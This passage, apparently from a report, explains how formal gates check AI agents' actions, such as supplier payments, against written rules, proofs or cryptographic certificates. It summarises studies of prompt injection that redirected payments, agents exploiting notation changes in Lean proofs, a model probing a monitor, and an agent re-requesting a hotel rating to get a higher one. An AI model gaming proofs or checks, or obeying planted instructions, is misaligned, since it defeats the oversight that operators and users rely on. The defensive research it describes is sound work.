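Applicants can also be harmed without being refused automatically. Suppose an automated check immediately approves 60% of applicants from one group and 30% from another, and the rest wait two months for an officer. The second group waits much more often, and a late visa can be useless to someone invited to a wedding. Officers may also be more suspicious of an application if they know it failed the check. An organization should therefore compare waiting times and refusal rates among the people who don't pass.

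The choice of which decisions to automate should depend on who each kind of error would harm and whether they could undo it, rather than on a fixed rule of "approve automatically, refuse by hand." This test favors automating approvals for a small, capped refund, but for a strong painkiller it may favor automating neither approvals nor refusals.

### Who answers for a false license

Suppose the payment gate sends the glassware supplier's 4,100 to a fraudster because someone backdated the change of account. The organization will usually still owe the supplier. The gate's finding that all four conditions were true isn't normally a defense, because the supplier never agreed to rely on the gate. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal took a similar view in a case where Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its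 own actions, but the tribunal held the airline liable.

So the operator, the organization that uses the gate, is usually held responsible first. Whether it can then recover the loss from someone else depends partly on the kind of false license. If the precondition was false, the obvious party to pursue is whoever supplied the bad evidence, such as a company paid to verify bank accounts. If the precondition held but wasn't enough, the fault lies in the rule rather than the evidence. If one of the operator's employees wrote the rule, the operator generally bears the loss. An outside vendor may owe compensation if it promised a check that it didn't provide, but it will probably argue that the operator chose the conditions, and its contract may limit what it owes. If a duplicate invoice was paid, the simplest remedy is to ask the supplier for the money back.

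German tax law places some liability on suppliers of evidence. Employers, insurers and others send data electronically to the tax authorities, who treat it as the taxpayer's own information unless the taxpayer provides something different. Under section 72a(4) of the tax code, a sender that transmits wrong data intentionally or through gross negligence is liable for the lost tax. This gives the sender a reason to be careful even when no official will look at the data. An organization that buys account checks could ask for a similar term in the contract.

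The market access rule puts more of the responsibility on the operator. A broker can buy a gate from a vendor, but it keeps its regulatory duty. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff allow brokers to use independent risk tools only if the brokers keep exclusive control of them and do their own due diligence rather than just accept what the vendor tells them.

Responsibility is less clear in Utah. The terms of service of Doctronic, the company that supplies the prescription agent, disclaim liability for the system, and Stanford Law School lists accountability for errors among the pilot's open questions. A court might not enforce the disclaimer against an injured patient, but the patient would have to sue first. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, is clearer for some injuries. It treats software as a product,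 so a manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defect even if it wasn't careless. The directive covers injury and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help an organization whose gate approved a payment to a fraudster.

An organization can settle much of this in advance by stating in its contracts who is responsible for each assumption behind the license. It also needs to record which version of the rule the gate applied and what evidence it used. Without that record, the account-checking company can blame the rule, the vendor can blame the evidence, and the organization may be unable to prove either wrong.

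## Writing the precondition and testing what it says

Before a program can apply a license, someone has to turn a written policy into exact conditions. Organizations usually write policies for people who already know the business. For example, an accounts policy might be to pay established suppliers promptly if the goods have arrived, the amount is reasonable and the department can afford it. A clerk can follow that policy, but a program would need definitions of "established" and "reasonable", which the policy doesn't include.

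### From the manual to the formal rule

AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises authors to state who may act, with which tool and under what conditions, and to replace words like "reasonable" with a number. The payment conditions already follow much of this advice, replacing "established" with an account that has not changed for 30 days and "reasonable" with a cap of 5,000. But they leave some choices to whoever writes the program.

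The cap needs a unit. If the payment tool expects amounts in cents, a program that compares the amount with 5,000 will stop every payment above 50. The condition that no earlier payment settled the invoice needs a rule for failed and pending payments. A payment the bank returned shouldn't count, because the supplier is still owed the money, but one sent an hour ago that hasn't arrived yet should.

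AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* recommends stating whether a rule concerns attempts or outcomes, what period it covers, and what connects an earlier event to the present one. In one example, a refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval for the same charge, because otherwise approval of one refund would permit any other.

The payment conditions lack two links of this kind. They require the payee's account to be in the register, but not to belong to the supplier who sent the invoice. They cap the amount, but don't require it to equal the amount invoiced. The agent could respond to the packaging firm's invoice for 3,200 by sending 4,900 to another registered supplier and still satisfy every condition. A clerk would understand that the policy implies both requirements, but a program applies only the written conditions.

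Cedar, an open-source language for access rules that AWS developed, is close enough to English for a non-programmer to follow. With the gaps closed, the license might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"payments",
  action == Action::"pay_invoice",
  resource
)
when {
  context.account == context.supplierRegisteredAccount &&
  context.daysSinceAccountChange >= 30 &&
  context.invoiceMatchesOrder &&
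  context.invoiceMatchesDelivery &&
  context.amountCents == context.invoiceTotalCents &&
  context.amountCents <= 500000 &&
  context.amountCents <= context.budgetLeftCents &&
  context.unreturnedPaymentsOnInvoice == 0
};
```

The symbol "&&" means "and", and each name beginning with "context" stands for a fact about this payment. The agent proposes the account and the amount, and the gate has to find or calculate the rest. Cedar does not store earlier actions, so the number of earlier payments must come from the payment records. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule.

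### Rules that admit too much, too little or nothing

A rule can allow harmful actions, block legitimate work, or contain conditions that no case could satisfy. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes automated checks for all three faults.

A small mistake can make a rule allow every request or none. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* shows a refund rule that requires the customer to be in both the Gold and the Platinum tier. The "and" should have been "or", so no customer qualifies. Another rule allows a discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100, so every order qualifies. Cedar's analysis tool converts rules into logical formulas to check whether they allow all requests or none. It also detects when a "forbid" rule cancels out a "permit" rule.

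The tool can also compare two versions of a rule, which is useful because an edit can do the opposite of what it appears to do. Suppose the license admits a payment unless the supplier is on a list of disputed accounts. Someone changes the exception to require that the supplier is on the list *and* the payment exceeds 1,000. The rule is longer and looks stricter, but it now admits payments of up to 1,000 to suppliers in dispute.

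These checks find rules that admit everything or nothing. A rule that lets the agent pay the wrong supplier admits some payments and stops others, so it passes them. To find that fault, someone has to compare the rule with what the organization wants.

### Having a language model translate the policy

An organization with a long policy may ask a language model to write the formal rules. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that models usually get the syntax right but often the meaning wrong. It found no study with a meaning-error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

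One way to catch such errors is *back-translation*. A model that hasn't seen the original policy describes the formal rule in ordinary language, and the system compares that description with the original sentence. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses this method and also requires a rule for every relevant part of the policy and a source in the policy for every rule. In a test in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), back-translation caught 26 of 31 translation errors. In the five it missed, the translation had dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. Dropping a condition is particularly dangerous in a license because the license then covers more cases. *AutoCedar* (2026) relies more on human reviewers, who approve a small formal piece for each sentence before a program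 checks the finished policy against the approved pieces.

It's also easy to mistake a strict translation for a good one. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model translate an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records, then applied the translated rules to recordings of earlier runs. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change a record. They present this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than earlier, hand-written ones. But they didn't measure whether agents could still finish their tasks, so many of the blocks may have stopped legitimate work. They themselves warn that overly narrow rules lead developers to switch protection off.

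### Structural faults in extracted rules

*NOMOS*, published in October 2026, gives unusually detailed figures on what goes wrong. Its compiler, a program that turns policies into rules, splits a policy into clauses and asks a language model to propose rules for each. The model can only choose a condition from a fixed list and name the tools that condition should apply to. The model makes five attempts, and the compiler keeps the rules that appear in most of them. A check that uses no language model compares the candidate rules with the list of tools and the inputs each tool accepts.

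The team applied the compiler to the written policies in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Of the candidate rules, 29 of 79 for an airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for a retailer (13%) had structural faults:

| Fault | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers every tool, with no sound way to narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| The condition needs information that the tool doesn't receive | 8 | 1 |
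| Nothing in the system could ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule demands the customer's confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |

The last fault came from a clause telling agents to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that identify a customer by email or by name and zip code. No conversation could have got past the first step. The mechanical pass exempted those two tools, using a table of which tools can satisfy each condition.

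After merging duplicates and dropping minority proposals, the compiler kept ten airline rules and five retail rules. In a separate test, the team turned off all the mechanical checks, and 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A more powerful model made some of the same errors, so switching to it did not remove the need for checks.

The mechanical pass examines rules one at a time, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool the other requires. It also can't detect a rule that is well formed but wrong in meaning. For example, a telecom policy required agents to make sure a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests when a bill was overdue.

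The team found this error by replaying the rules over old transcripts of an agent that had worked without a gate. In runs where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition applied to a tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The error was therefore in applying the condition to payment requests, and deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful restriction.

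Replay can miss faulty rules. The team flagged a rule only if it refused at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs, and one faulty airline rule refused a smaller share. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets those passengers change cabin. One tool handles both, and the rule blocked both. Comparing the compiled rules with a hand-written set didn't reveal the mistake, because the hand-written set contained it too. The team found it by having another model judge individual refusals against the full policy and then checking the disagreements.

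### What the compiled rules prevented

The team counted breaches with a hand-written checker that was separate from the rules the gate enforced. The airline agent broke the policy in 234 of 353 state-changing calls (66.3%) without the gate and in 3 of 116 (2.6%) with it. In retail, breaches fell from 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) to 40 of 582 (6.9%).

With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes, which gave it fewer chances to break a rule. But the share of airline runs that completed the task without a breach also rose, from 32.4% to 47.6%. In retail, the number of changes barely fell, so lower activity can't explain the improvement there.

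The size of the improvement depends on how one reads the policy. The most common breach was making a change without the customer's confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the gate reduces the breach rate from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for retail.

Of the 40 remaining retail breaches, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. The gate in *NOMOS* admits any call that no rule blocks, so a clause that has no rule goes unenforced. A license blocks any type of action that the organization forgot to cover, but if the organization leaves a condition out of the license, that condition also goes unenforced.

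The team also tested the gate against prompt injection in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted attacks. AgentDojo has no written policy, so the team wrote one for its banking tasks. The policy allowed payments only to recipients whom the account holder had named or who already appeared in the transaction history. Without the gate, the attack succeeded in 134 of 288 combinations of task and attack (46.5%). With the gate, no money reached the attacker's account, although the agent attempted the attacker's transaction in 122 of the combinations.

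In eight of the 288, however, the agent made the payment the attack called for but sent it to someone already in the transaction history. With a different model as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 combinations and moved $41,250. The policy allowed these payments, so they were false licenses in which the precondition held but wasn't enough. *NOMOS* suggests a condition that ties each payment to a request for that payment, but does not test one. In the supplier license, the link between account, amount and invoice is such a condition.

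The gate also blocked some legitimate actions. On banking tasks with no attack, the agent's success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though the difference could be due to chance in a test of only 16 tasks. In two of the three refusals, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. The rule can't distinguish that number from one that an attacker planted. The true drop in success rate may be larger, because the team had already revised the policy after its first version blocked ordinary tasks.

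The same approach did much worse on workplace messaging, where task success without an attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Agents there routinely act on links and names they find in other people's messages, so a rule that admits only what the user named suits payments much better.

### Proving a property of every sequence of actions

Replay covers only sequences of actions that have already happened. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) shows how to prove that a policy prevents certain outcomes over sequences of any length.

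Their monitor for coding agents tracks where data goes, like the program that Hossain and colleagues built. It gives each file a sensitivity label and passes the label on whenever data moves. If an agent copies a confidential inventory into a status report, the monitor blocks the report's upload, even if it allowed the same command before the copy. The monitor runs a command in a disposable layer over the file system to find out what it does, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them.

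The proof works by induction. Let *S* be the state of the system, including the file labels and what the agent has read, and let *δ(S, a)* be the state after action *a*. An *invariant* *I* is a property that should always hold. It is enough to prove two things:

$$I(S_0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(S)\ \wedge\ \text{policy allows } a \text{ in } S\ \Rightarrow\ I(\delta(S,a))$$

The invariant holds at the start, and no permitted action can break it, so it holds after any number of actions. For payments, the invariant could be that a department has spent no more than its budget. This is true before the first payment, and the gate allows a payment only if the new total stays within the budget, so it remains true after every payment.

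Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for a policy with 24 rules. Two of them are that secret files never enter the agent's working memory and that blocked websites never receive data. A language model writes each proof in Lean, a formal language, and a computer checks every step. If the model can't find a proof, it looks for a sequence of actions that breaks the invariant, which shows the policy's author what to fix.

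The proof concerns abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", so its guarantee applies to real commands only if the monitor correctly recognizes what each one does. An early version of the monitor failed to track hard links, which give the same file a second name. Such a gap can let data leak even though the proof is still valid, much as faulty records did with LEANGUARD. In tests where another model tried to get past the monitor, that model's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the team fixed the gaps.

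Other attacks break no invariant, such as adding malicious code to a file the agent is allowed to edit. By the team's count, 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in another require someone or something to judge the content. A policy that refused every action would satisfy all seven invariants, so the proof can't show that a policy is usable.

The team tested this by replaying recorded runs. The monitor blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Some of these harmless runs had opened secret files while searching the whole disk for a word. The team had used benchmark runs to refine the policy, so the error rate could be higher on unfamiliar work.

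### How convenience widens a license

Even a well-tested rule can become too broad once people start adding exceptions. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. It reports a figure of 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules with almost the same effect, such as allowing every command that starts Python. A Python program can delete files or send them anywhere, so permission to run any Python program effectively allows anything. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 43% is a share of all active users or only of those with a rule, but these broad rules are common either way.

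A user who has approved five harmless Python scripts and then writes a rule to allow them automatically probably wants to avoid a sixth prompt. The rule covers every script started the same way, including ones the user has never seen. Claude Code's auto mode suspends these broad rules so that its classifier still checks the commands.

The payment license could widen in the same way. Suppose the gate stops payments to several longtime suppliers that recently changed banks, and they complain about late payment. Someone in accounts adds an exception to the 30-day condition for any supplier the organization has used for more than five years. The complaints stop, but the gate now releases the 4,100 to the glassware supplier's nine-day-old account. Having used a supplier for years doesn't show who asked for the new account. A narrower exception would apply only when a record shows that someone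 in accounts phoned the supplier on its old number and confirmed the change.

### From draft to fixed version

An organization can write and test a license in five steps:

1. Draft the rule from the policy. For each sentence of the policy, note which condition enforces it, or that the matter stays with human reviewers. Give each condition a unit, a period and an exact boundary, and make the gate fail closed.

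2. Search for cases that comply with the rule and still do harm. Take each harm that the organization fears and try to construct a payment that causes it while satisfying every condition. For example, a supplier might reissue an unpaid-looking invoice under a new number. The order and delivery match, and there is no earlier payment on the new number, so the Cedar rule above would pay twice. The rule should instead compare the invoice with goods that the organization has received and not yet paid for.

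3. Replay the rule over past payments, including known mistakes and frauds, and count the refusals that each condition causes. Suppose the draft admits only 5,200 of April's 10,000 payments, because 1,800 otherwise valid invoices include a delivery charge that isn't on the order. If buyers put the charge on future orders, coverage could rise to 70% without weakening the rule. The organization should keep some months of payments aside to test the revised version, since a rule usually does better on the cases that its author used to adjust it.

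4. Have someone else review the rule. Give them the formal version alone and ask them to describe what it admits, then compare their description with the policy. They should also decide some borderline cases from the policy by hand, such as an account that changed exactly 30 days ago, before seeing the gate's answers. If they start from the author's draft, they may repeat the author's misreading.

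5. Fix the version. Store the rule under a version number with its limits, its tests and the code that calculates its facts, and have the gate record that number with every decision. Any later change, including a temporary exception, gets a new number and goes through steps 2 to 4 again. The reviewer should see a list of every past payment that the new version would treat differently.

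## Supplying the evidence and checking it

Even after the organization fixes the version of the rule, each payment needs evidence that it meets the conditions. The gate can look up the facts and apply the rule itself, or the agent can submit evidence with the payment. That evidence can be a mathematical proof about the payment or a cryptographic certificate showing that a condition holds without revealing the underlying data. Any of these methods could work for the payment of 3,200 to the packaging firm, but they differ in what the organization has to build and what it has to trust.

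### A fixed rule applied to trusted facts

LEANGUARD, the gate that Sankar and colleagues built, applies a fixed rule. When an agent proposes an action, the gate assembles a context *c*, which consists of the proposed action, facts from the organization's own database and a log of earlier events. It then applies this formula:

$$\text{allow}(c) \iff \bigvee_{p} p(c)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{r} r(c)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{f} \neg f(c)\ \wedge\ \text{ErrorFree}(c)$$

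The gate allows the action if at least one permit *p* holds, every requirement *r* holds, no prohibition *f* applies, and every check ran without an error.

For the packaging firm's payment, the permit might allow this agent to pay invoices. The requirements are the conditions on the account, order, delivery, amount, budget and earlier payments, and a prohibition might cover banned payees. The payment satisfies all of these rules, so the gate releases the money. The glassware supplier's payment fails one requirement because the supplier's account changed nine days ago, so the gate stops it regardless of any permits.

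Keeping requirements separate from permits guards against careless exceptions. In the Cedar license, the conditions are part of a single permit, so someone who adds a second permit for urgent invoices could leave out the 30-day condition. Only a separate "forbid" rule would prevent that mistake. In LEANGUARD, a requirement that covers all payments still applies under the new permit.

Rules can also require that an event happened earlier, or that a condition has held ever since a particular event. For example, a payment rule could require that the supplier's account has not changed since someone in accounts verified it.

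The agent's own statements don't count as evidence, because the agent may be mistaken or repeating something an attacker planted. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, a shop's agent reads a hidden note saying the customer has already approved an exchange. It then tries to put the price difference on the attacker's gift card. The gate denies the exchange because there is no confirmation on record and no such card on the customer's account. A real confirmation comes from a separate screen, covers one exact action and works only once.

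### What LEANGUARD prevented, and at what cost

Sankar and colleagues tested five language models on 278 simulated customer-service tasks each. The agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 runs, without the gate and none with it. The first number may be higher, because the team couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented.

That zero follows from the design, since the gate runs only actions the rules allow. The judge model's results are more informative because it applied the full written policy. The judge flagged 9.7% of runs without the gate and 6.5% of runs with a version of the gate that gave agents the reason for a denial.

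The 6.5% are the 88 runs in the audit described earlier. The judge flagged 97 calls in those runs, 34 of which concerned behavior that no rule covered, such as handing a customer over to a human agent. Fourteen of those 34 concerned the order in which the agent handled the customer's requests, which the written policy didn't regulate either. So at most 20 of the 97 calls involved requirements that nobody had formalized.

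The read-only test described earlier stopped most attacks but also most ordinary work, mainly because of its permissions. Agents completed 1,918 ordinary tasks without the gate that they did not complete with it. In 992 of these, all medical, the gate had blocked the patient's registration. Another 810 needed permission to change something, which nobody had granted.

The 289 attacks that still succeeded, including those hidden in material the agent read, did harm through what the agent wrote, such as a wrong bill amount or a false statement of company policy. In none of them did the gate admit an action that changed anything. Similarly, a payment gate can stop the agent from sending money, but not from telling a supplier in a chat that the money is on its way.

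On the customer-service tasks, where the rules allowed changes, the gate reduced task completion much less. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate and 70.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the gate gave no reason for its denials, they completed 68.9%. Agents that received a reason repeated fewer blocked calls and more often met the missing requirement and then completed the action (48 times, compared with 34).

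Writing the rules takes more work. The customer-service policies needed 45 rules and 583 lines of code to cover 43 tools. A language model drafted them and people corrected them. For the attack tests, the team also had to describe what each of 199 tools does. The gate blocks any call whose effect it can't determine, and nearly half of the calls it blocked for this reason were general shell commands. The approach therefore suits a tool that pays one invoice much better than a tool that runs any command.

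Applying the rule should take very little time. Rashie proposes a similar gate for trading agents, with rules such as a ban on trades above 10% of the capital available that day. The gate turns each order into a mathematical claim, which the proof checker Lean tries to prove. With 2 million available, an order for 150,000 passes and one for 250,000 fails. Proving a claim that compares two numbers is hardly different from calculating the answer. Rashie's figure of five microseconds per check comes from AWS's tests of Cedar, and Rashie reports no tests of the trading gate. Even a check a thousand times slower would add little to the seconds a language model needs to propose a payment.

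### A proof for every action

Sankar and colleagues proved once that their gate applies its rules correctly, so it evaluates each action without a new proof. Ciliberto and colleagues require the agent to submit a proof with every action. The people involved write a contract stating what must stay true, along with a model of each tool that lists all its possible results. The gate uses the contract and the models to determine what the agent has to prove, and runs the action only if the proof is valid.

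Let *s* be a state of the records, *C(s)* the contract's constraints, and *v* what the agent can see. Let *D(s, s′)* mean that the proposed action could lead from *s* to *s′*, including partway through. Leaving aside changes that happen while the agent is preparing its proof, the agent has to prove that

$$\forall s:\ \big(\text{View}(s)=v \wedge C(s)\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \Big(\exists s'\, D(s,s')\ \wedge\ \forall s'\,\big(D(s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\big)\Big)$$

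From any state that satisfies the contract and matches what the agent can see, every possible result of the action must also satisfy the contract. The model must also list at least one result. Otherwise, an action that the model didn't cover would pass automatically, because there would be no results to break the contract.

Suppose the department's budget is 40,000 and the gate's ledger has reserved 29,000 of it for payments. Under the contract, the reserved total must never exceed 40,000. A request to pay the packaging firm either leaves the ledger unchanged or adds an entry for 3,200. The agent therefore has to prove that both possible totals, 29,000 and 32,200, are at most 40,000, and the proof takes one line.

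The proof is harder when the agent can see less. If the agent knew only that at least 3,000 was left, it couldn't prove that the payment was safe, because the budget might have exactly 3,000 left. The gate would stop the payment even though 11,000 was available.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the method with a scripted session in which a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the contract requires a rating of at least 7 and the hotel has none. The agent requests a rating, gets a 5, and asks again to try to get a higher one, but the gate returns the recorded 5. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the family's passport to an unknown address, and it can't prove that the recipient is approved. The gate stops both actions because the statements that the agent would have to prove are false,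 not because it detects the commission or the fraud.

The gate, not the agent, must write the statement to be proved. Otherwise the agent could redefine a symbol so that the statement just meant "true", and then prove that. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have already exploited changes of notation in a system for submitting Lean proofs.

### What a proof adds to a fixed rule

The main advantage of proofs is flexibility. In the travel example, the family has a budget of 2,000 euros for three nights. A rule that capped each night at 600 would keep the agent within budget, but it would reject a first night at 900 followed by two at 500, even though the total is only 1,900. With proofs, the agent can divide the money in any way that stays within the total.

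A better fixed rule could do the same by comparing the running total with 2,000, just as the payment license compares each payment with the remaining budget. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that a fixed rule can enforce the exact condition if a program can decide whether that condition holds, though someone has to work out the rule first. They also prove that any safe rule using the same information allows only actions that satisfy their condition. An agent that can find the necessary proofs can therefore take every action that such a rule would allow.

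For supplier payments, the exact rule is easy to write, so proofs add little. They are more useful when the safe actions are too varied to describe in advance. Suppose the agent writes a script to correct thousands of supplier records, and the organization wants to be sure that the script never changes a bank account number. A list of acceptable scripts would leave out most safe scripts, but the agent might be able to prove that the one it wrote never changes those numbers.

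Nobody has yet shown that this works well in practice. Ciliberto and colleagues prove their theorems and check them in Lean, but they don't measure how often agents find the proofs they need, how long that takes or how much useful work gets done. They recommend that any evaluation report completed tasks alongside violations and rejected actions, so that a gate can't look successful by rejecting everything.

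### What the guarantee assumes

The central theorem of Ciliberto and colleagues covers every possible agent, including one working against its users. If seven assumptions hold, the contract's intended protection holds in the real world from when the contract starts until it closes. The reasoning resembles the earlier proof that no permitted action can break an invariant, but the theorem also requires the records to keep describing the world correctly.

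None of the assumptions depends on the agent's intentions or ability. An organization can replace its payment agent with a newer model without redoing the argument, as long as the new agent has no additional access. The assumptions about everything else make up the trusted base. For payments, they might look like this:

| Assumption | What it means for payments | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|
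| Coverage | The tool's model includes every result that a payment could have | The developer of the payment program |
| Fidelity | The ledger correctly describes the payments, or overstates them | The developer for the ledger, the bank for the charges |
| Adequacy | Keeping the ledger within budget gives the protection that the organization wants | The manager who approved the contract |
| Isolation | The agent can't edit the ledger or send money by another route | Whoever runs the gate |
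| Sound checking, safe automatic steps and correct execution (three assumptions) | The gate accepts only valid proofs, its own automatic steps obey the contract, and it runs exactly the action that the agent proved safe | The gate's supplier |

Fidelity is the easiest to overlook, because the ledger can obey the contract perfectly while the bank account does not. For each payment *j*, let *r<sub>j</sub>* be the amount that the gate reserved in the ledger, *u<sub>j</sub>* the limit that it gave the bank, and *a<sub>j</sub>* the amount that the bank has actually charged. Ciliberto and colleagues require

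$$a_j \le u_j \le r_j$$

at all times. Adding this up over all payments shows that the actual charges can't exceed the reserved total, which the contract keeps at or below 40,000.

To keep the inequality true, the gate writes the ledger entry before it contacts the bank, so a charge can't arrive before its entry. The bank must also never charge more than the limit, including fees, and no proof about the ledger can establish that it won't. If the bank could add a fee of up to 15 to the packaging firm's payment, the gate would have to reserve 3,215.

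Adequacy can be proved only in part. If the ledger's total is within the budget and the ledger describes the charges correctly, arithmetic shows that spending is within the budget too. The organization has to decide whether staying within the budget is enough.

Even with a proof for each action, LEANGUARD's guarantee still depends on similar assumptions about its records, its rules and the agent's access. Requiring proofs means the organization must also trust the tool models, but it doesn't have to work out in advance which actions are safe.

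### Assigning responsibility for the trusted base

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest four ways to deal with an assumption:

- Prove it. A developer could prove that the payment program always writes the ledger entry first.
- Make someone responsible for it. The bank could agree in its contract never to charge more than the limit.
- Reduce the risk that it fails. The accounts department could compare bank statements with the ledger every day.
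- Accept the risk. The organization could decide that the gate won't protect it from wasteful purchases.

The organization can combine these, since the accounts department would probably want to check the statements even if the bank had made a promise. Before the gate goes live, the organization should record who is responsible for each assumption, what evidence supports it and what happens if it is false.

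But accepting responsibility for a failure isn't evidence that it won't happen. A bank that promises compensation for overcharging may still overcharge, and until it pays, the department is over its budget. The organization should also revisit the record whenever something in the trusted base changes. If the bank introduced a new fee, for example, the organization would need to recheck every license that relied on the bank's old limits, even though the rules and the agent hadn't changed.

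### A certificate that hides the data

The gate may not always be allowed to read the records it needs. Suppose the bank will release a payment only if it satisfies the organization's license, but the organization doesn't want the bank to see its orders, deliveries and budgets. Gabbay proposes a cryptographic certificate that would let the bank confirm that the conditions hold without seeing the private data or having to trust the agent.

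The method first turns a condition into a formula that equals zero if the condition is true and is positive if it is false. The translation works as follows:

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| *t* equals *u* | (*t* − *u*)² |
| *A* and *B* | formula for *A* + formula for *B* |
| *A* or *B* | formula for *A* × formula for *B* |
| A number is within a range | 0 if it is, 1 if it isn't |

Every formula is zero or positive, so a sum of formulas is zero only if all of them are zero, which matches "and". A product is zero if at least one of them is zero, which matches "or". Squaring the differences keeps errors from canceling each other. If one amount was 100 too high and another was 100 too low, the unsquared differences would add up to zero.

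Take a small part of the payment license: the amount must equal the invoice, and either the account has been unchanged for at least 30 days or someone in accounts has confirmed the change by phone. Let *a* be the amount and *v* the invoice total. Let *R* be 0 if the account is old enough and 1 if it isn't, and let *k* be 1 if there is a record of the phone call and 0 if there isn't. The condition becomes

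$$(a-v)^2 + R\,(k-1)^2 = 0$$

The left side can be worked out by hand:

| Payment | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging firm, 3,200 | (3,200 − 3,200)² + 0 × (0 − 1)² | 0, so it passes |
| Packaging firm's invoice for 3,200, but the agent pays 4,900 | (4,900 − 3,200)² + 0 × (0 − 1)² | 2,890,000, so it fails |
| Glassware supplier, 4,100, no phone call | (4,100 − 4,100)² + 1 × (0 − 1)² | 1, so it fails |
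| Glassware supplier, 4,100, after the phone call | (4,100 − 4,100)² + 1 × (1 − 1)² | 0, so it passes |

The same approach can handle calculations with several steps. Gabbay's example is a table for powers of 2. Each column contains one result and points to the earlier result it depends on. To certify that 2² = 4, the table must also contain 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1. A table with only the correct final answer fails because the steps that justify it are missing. A certificate for a department's running total could link each payment to the previous total in the same way.

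### What the bank would check

The agent, or a separate program working for it, would use the private data to produce a short cryptographic proof that the formula equals zero. The certificate contains this proof, the proposed action, any public data needed to check the proof, and identifiers for the policy version and the approved cryptographic settings. The bank checks the proof without having to repeat the calculation, and rejects the payment if the check fails.

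If *w* is the private data and *F* is the formula, the proof establishes that

$$\exists w:\ F(\text{public data}, w) = 0$$

A valid certificate shows only that some data satisfy the condition. If the account's age is private and nothing connects it to the register, the agent can enter 400 days for the glassware supplier's nine-day-old account. The certificate would still be valid, because a 400-day-old account would pass.

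The formula therefore has to include a check on where the private data came from. The people who keep the register could, for example, sign and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. The certificate would then have to show that the account's age comes from the register with that fingerprint. A fraudster who backdated the entry before the signing would still get through. Privacy could even make that fraud harder to spot, since the bank couldn't see the date to notice anything odd about it.

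The certificate also adds to what an organization has to trust. Gabbay notes that it doesn't prove that the program which translated the policy has no bugs or that someone chose the cryptographic settings properly. The proposal doesn't measure how long certificates take to produce, which Gabbay lists among the open questions. An organization can't yet tell from this work whether it could produce certificates fast enough for 10,000 payments a month.

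### Choosing a design

The designs differ mainly in who does the work and what the gate has to know:

| Design | Who supplies the evidence | What the gate computes | Additions to the trusted base | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The organization's records | Whether the conditions hold | The program that applies the rule | Writing the rules and describing the tools |
| Proof for each action | The agent, using what it can see of the records | What the agent must prove, and whether the proof is valid | The proof checker and the tool models | Modelling the tools and finding proofs |
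| Cryptographic certificate | The agent or a separate program, using private data | Whether the certificate is valid | The translation into formulas, the cryptography and the link to the original records | Building the system and producing certificates |

A fixed rule is the best choice for supplier payments. The organization already holds the records, and each condition is a simple comparison, so asking the agent for a proof would only add a step that could fail. A fixed rule is also best for small refunds, and for prescription renewals where the pharmacy can see the patient's record. LEANGUARD is also the only one of the three with results from tests on agents.

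Proofs make more sense when an outside company's agent needs freedom to plan, as in the travel contract, where the family can't inspect the agency's agent but can agree on limits for what it does. They also make more sense when the action is itself a program, like the script that corrects supplier records. In both cases the organization should first try the method on past tasks to find out how many of the safe actions the agent can prove safe.

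Certificates are worth considering only if whoever runs the gate isn't allowed to see the evidence. A lender might need to know that an applicant is over the minimum age without learning the date of birth, or a pharmacy might need to know that a patient takes no conflicting drug without receiving the full medical record. An organization that both runs the gate and holds the data gains nothing by hiding the data from itself.

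An organization can also use different designs for different actions by the same agent. It could apply the fixed rule to ordinary payments and require a proof for the occasional script that changes supplier records. If the agent couldn't find a proof, the script would go to a reviewer, as would a payment that failed one of the conditions.

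## Tying the check to the action that follows

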